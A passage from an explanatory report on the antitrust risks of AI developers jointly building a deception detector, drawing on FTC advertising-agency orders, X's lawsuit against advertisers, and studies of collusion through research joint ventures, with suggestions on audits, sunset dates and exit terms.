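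In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, which settled the same day without admitting liability. The sixth group, Havas, agreed to a similar order after the FTC sued it on 30 June. Proskauer reports that a monitor will check compliance with the April orders for five years and that the orders will end after ten. An agency may follow one advertiser's list but may not offer that list to other clients.

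The FTC therefore accepted that an advertiser may avoid whatever content it likes, but objected to competing agencies deciding together what to avoid. By analogy, a bank could tell firm A to block every answer the detector flags, but firms A, B and C would take a serious risk if they promised one another to do so for all customers.

In a related private case, X, formerly Twitter, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several advertisers in August 2024, alleging that they had organised a boycott. The Federation closed GARM within days, and the defendants later won the case. The Federation maintained that advertisers had individually decided to leave because of changes after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, according to Social Media Today's *X loses lawsuit alleging advertisers' boycott was politically motivated*. Musk had cut up to 80% of the staff, including many who worked on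 safety, and had publicly insulted advertisers who wanted firmer assurances.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026, noting that the advertising group did not control its members' purchases (RTTNews, *U.S. District Court Dismisses X Corporation's Lawsuit On Alleged Advertiser Boycott*, 2026). According to Simpson Thacher (2026), which defended Tyson Foods, she concluded that X had not pleaded the kind of injury that antitrust law addresses, because "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". In July the Federation settled with X and agreed not to revive GARM or set up anything similar (Engadget, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*, 2026).

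X has appealed against the ruling in favour of the remaining advertisers. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly. In a neutral brief, described in *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*, the American Antitrust Institute accepts that X's losses would count as antitrust injury if the boycott unlawfully reduced competition, but takes no position on whether X plausibly alleged that it did.

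If A, B and C all stopped buying from a start-up that sold deception detectors, the start-up would be in a position like X's. It might lose a lawsuit under Judge Boyle's reasoning, but the FTC could still sue, because the agency does not have to show that it suffered an injury.

Neither set of cases shows how a court would weigh a genuine safety rationale. The advertising agencies settled before a judge could test the FTC's allegations, and X lost because of the harm it pleaded. The FTC's concern with political viewpoints also makes these cases unusual. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* considers it an open question when the First Amendment stops government agencies from opposing partly ideological boycotts. A detector that flags a model's own lies would attract little of this attention, but one that judges contested facts might attract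 a great deal. A, B and C moved towards judging facts when they lowered the cutoff in month 5.

### What economists have found

The cases cannot show how often joint research leads to collusion. Economists have studied this using the notices that research ventures file under the 1984 US Act. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) used market shares to test for collusion. Partners that use a venture to cut costs should sell more and gain share, while partners that use it to collude will lose share, because they sell less to raise prices and outsiders take some of their customers.

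Suppose the partners and the outsiders each sell 50 units. The partners then agree to sell 40, and the outsiders respond by selling 54. Total sales fall from 100 to 94, so prices rise, and the partners' share falls from 50% to about 43%. The researchers therefore treated a falling share as a sign that collusion outweighed any gain in efficiency.

In their 2010 working paper, Duso and colleagues started with 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. They matched 1,013 participating companies to financial records and compared them with non-participants in the same industries, controlling for research spending and earlier market shares. Companies that joined ventures only with non-competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. Companies in ventures with at least one competitor lost 0.17 points on average, which could easily be chance.

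The number of connected rivals mattered more. Many companies belonged to several ventures at once, and Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each belonged to more than 70. The researchers counted how many different competitors each company was connected to through its ventures. The quarter of companies with the largest networks lost 2.8 points, while the quarter with the smallest showed no significant change. The researchers estimated that a network becomes a problem once it includes about 18% of a company's direct competitors.

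If ten developers compete to sell assistants, firm A already meets two of its nine rivals, or 22%. But the study used broad industry categories with a median of 34 companies, so the threshold may not apply to a market with so few sellers. The estimates are also imprecise, since the 3.4-point gain is only about 1.7 times its standard error, a measure of chance variation, and the 2.8-point loss is about 2.1 times its standard error.

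The study also assumes that ventures mainly lower production costs. A safety project may raise costs or make an assistant slower, so A, B and C could lose customers to less careful rivals even if they are not colluding. The study describes the oil companies as convicted of collusion, but the 1990 appeal ruling it cites only allowed a lawsuit to proceed towards trial.

Sovinsky and Helland (2012), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, studied why companies join research ventures. In 1993 the Justice Department made it easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by confessing first, which made cartels riskier for their members. As IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion?* (2013) explains, this change should not affect companies that only want to do research together. If fewer companies join ventures after the change, some of those that joined before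 were probably hoping to collude.

The published study, *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022), is the main addition since 2014 and covers ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In the journal manuscript, Sovinsky reports that after the change, the probability of joining fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. A computer maker's 10% chance of joining would therefore have fallen to about 6%.

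This does not mean that 41% of the ventures were cartels. Tougher enforcement may also have deterred honest companies, because regular meetings with rivals became riskier if someone misread them. But the two studies are consistent with a 2008 laboratory experiment by Sigrid Suetens, cited by Duso and colleagues, in which cooperation on research made it easier for participants to collude on prices.

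The leniency study comes closer to measuring pretext because it concerns companies' motives when they join, whereas market shares would fall the same way whether the partners planned to collude or drifted into it. Both studies give A, B and C a reason to limit how many joint projects connect them. They don't provide an estimate of the risk for A, B and C, because neither study covers AI or separates safety research from other work.

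### Audits, measurement and ways out

An outside lawyer could audit scope by drawing 40 work items at random every quarter, including messages and code changes, and comparing them with the scope clause. If 10% of the work were out of scope, a sample of 40 would miss all of it about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰), while a sample of ten would miss it 35% of the time. If only 1% were out of scope, a sample of 40 would miss it about two-thirds of the time, so the lawyer should also check every new participant, change of test and refusal to share results.

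An audit also creates evidence. A plaintiff may be unable to obtain the lawyer's advice but can still ask about the underlying facts. A firm that learned of a breach and ignored it will look worse than one that never checked, so the firms should agree in advance who has the power to stop the work.

**Repeated spillover measurement.** A review after six months would have come too late in the example, so the evaluator should repeat the capabilities tests every quarter and compare the results with those from the start of the project. It should also track the share of honest mistakes that the detector flags. In the example, that share rose from 20% to 55% in month 5, two months before any firm trained an assistant on the detector's score, so tracking it would have given the earliest warning.

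**Sunset dates.** The agreement ends after 12 months unless the firms renew it. This deadline can encourage drift, because a team that wants to continue will look for new problems to justify another year. The firms should therefore renew only for the original purpose and negotiate a separate agreement for any new one. People who do not work on the project should decide whether to renew. If the project ends, each firm should keep its own detector so that users do not lose a working safeguard.

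If the firms have filed a notice under the 1984 Act, they must report changes in their membership or research aims. To do so, someone has to write down what the project now does, which is a useful check on drift.

Any firm should be able to leave the collaboration on short notice, without paying a penalty or giving up its own research. A large exit fee would discourage a worried partner from leaving and could look like the punishment that holds a cartel together. A firm that suspects its partners of pretext should consult its own antitrust lawyer before it announces its departure, because a partner that learns of the concern could report first and claim leniency.
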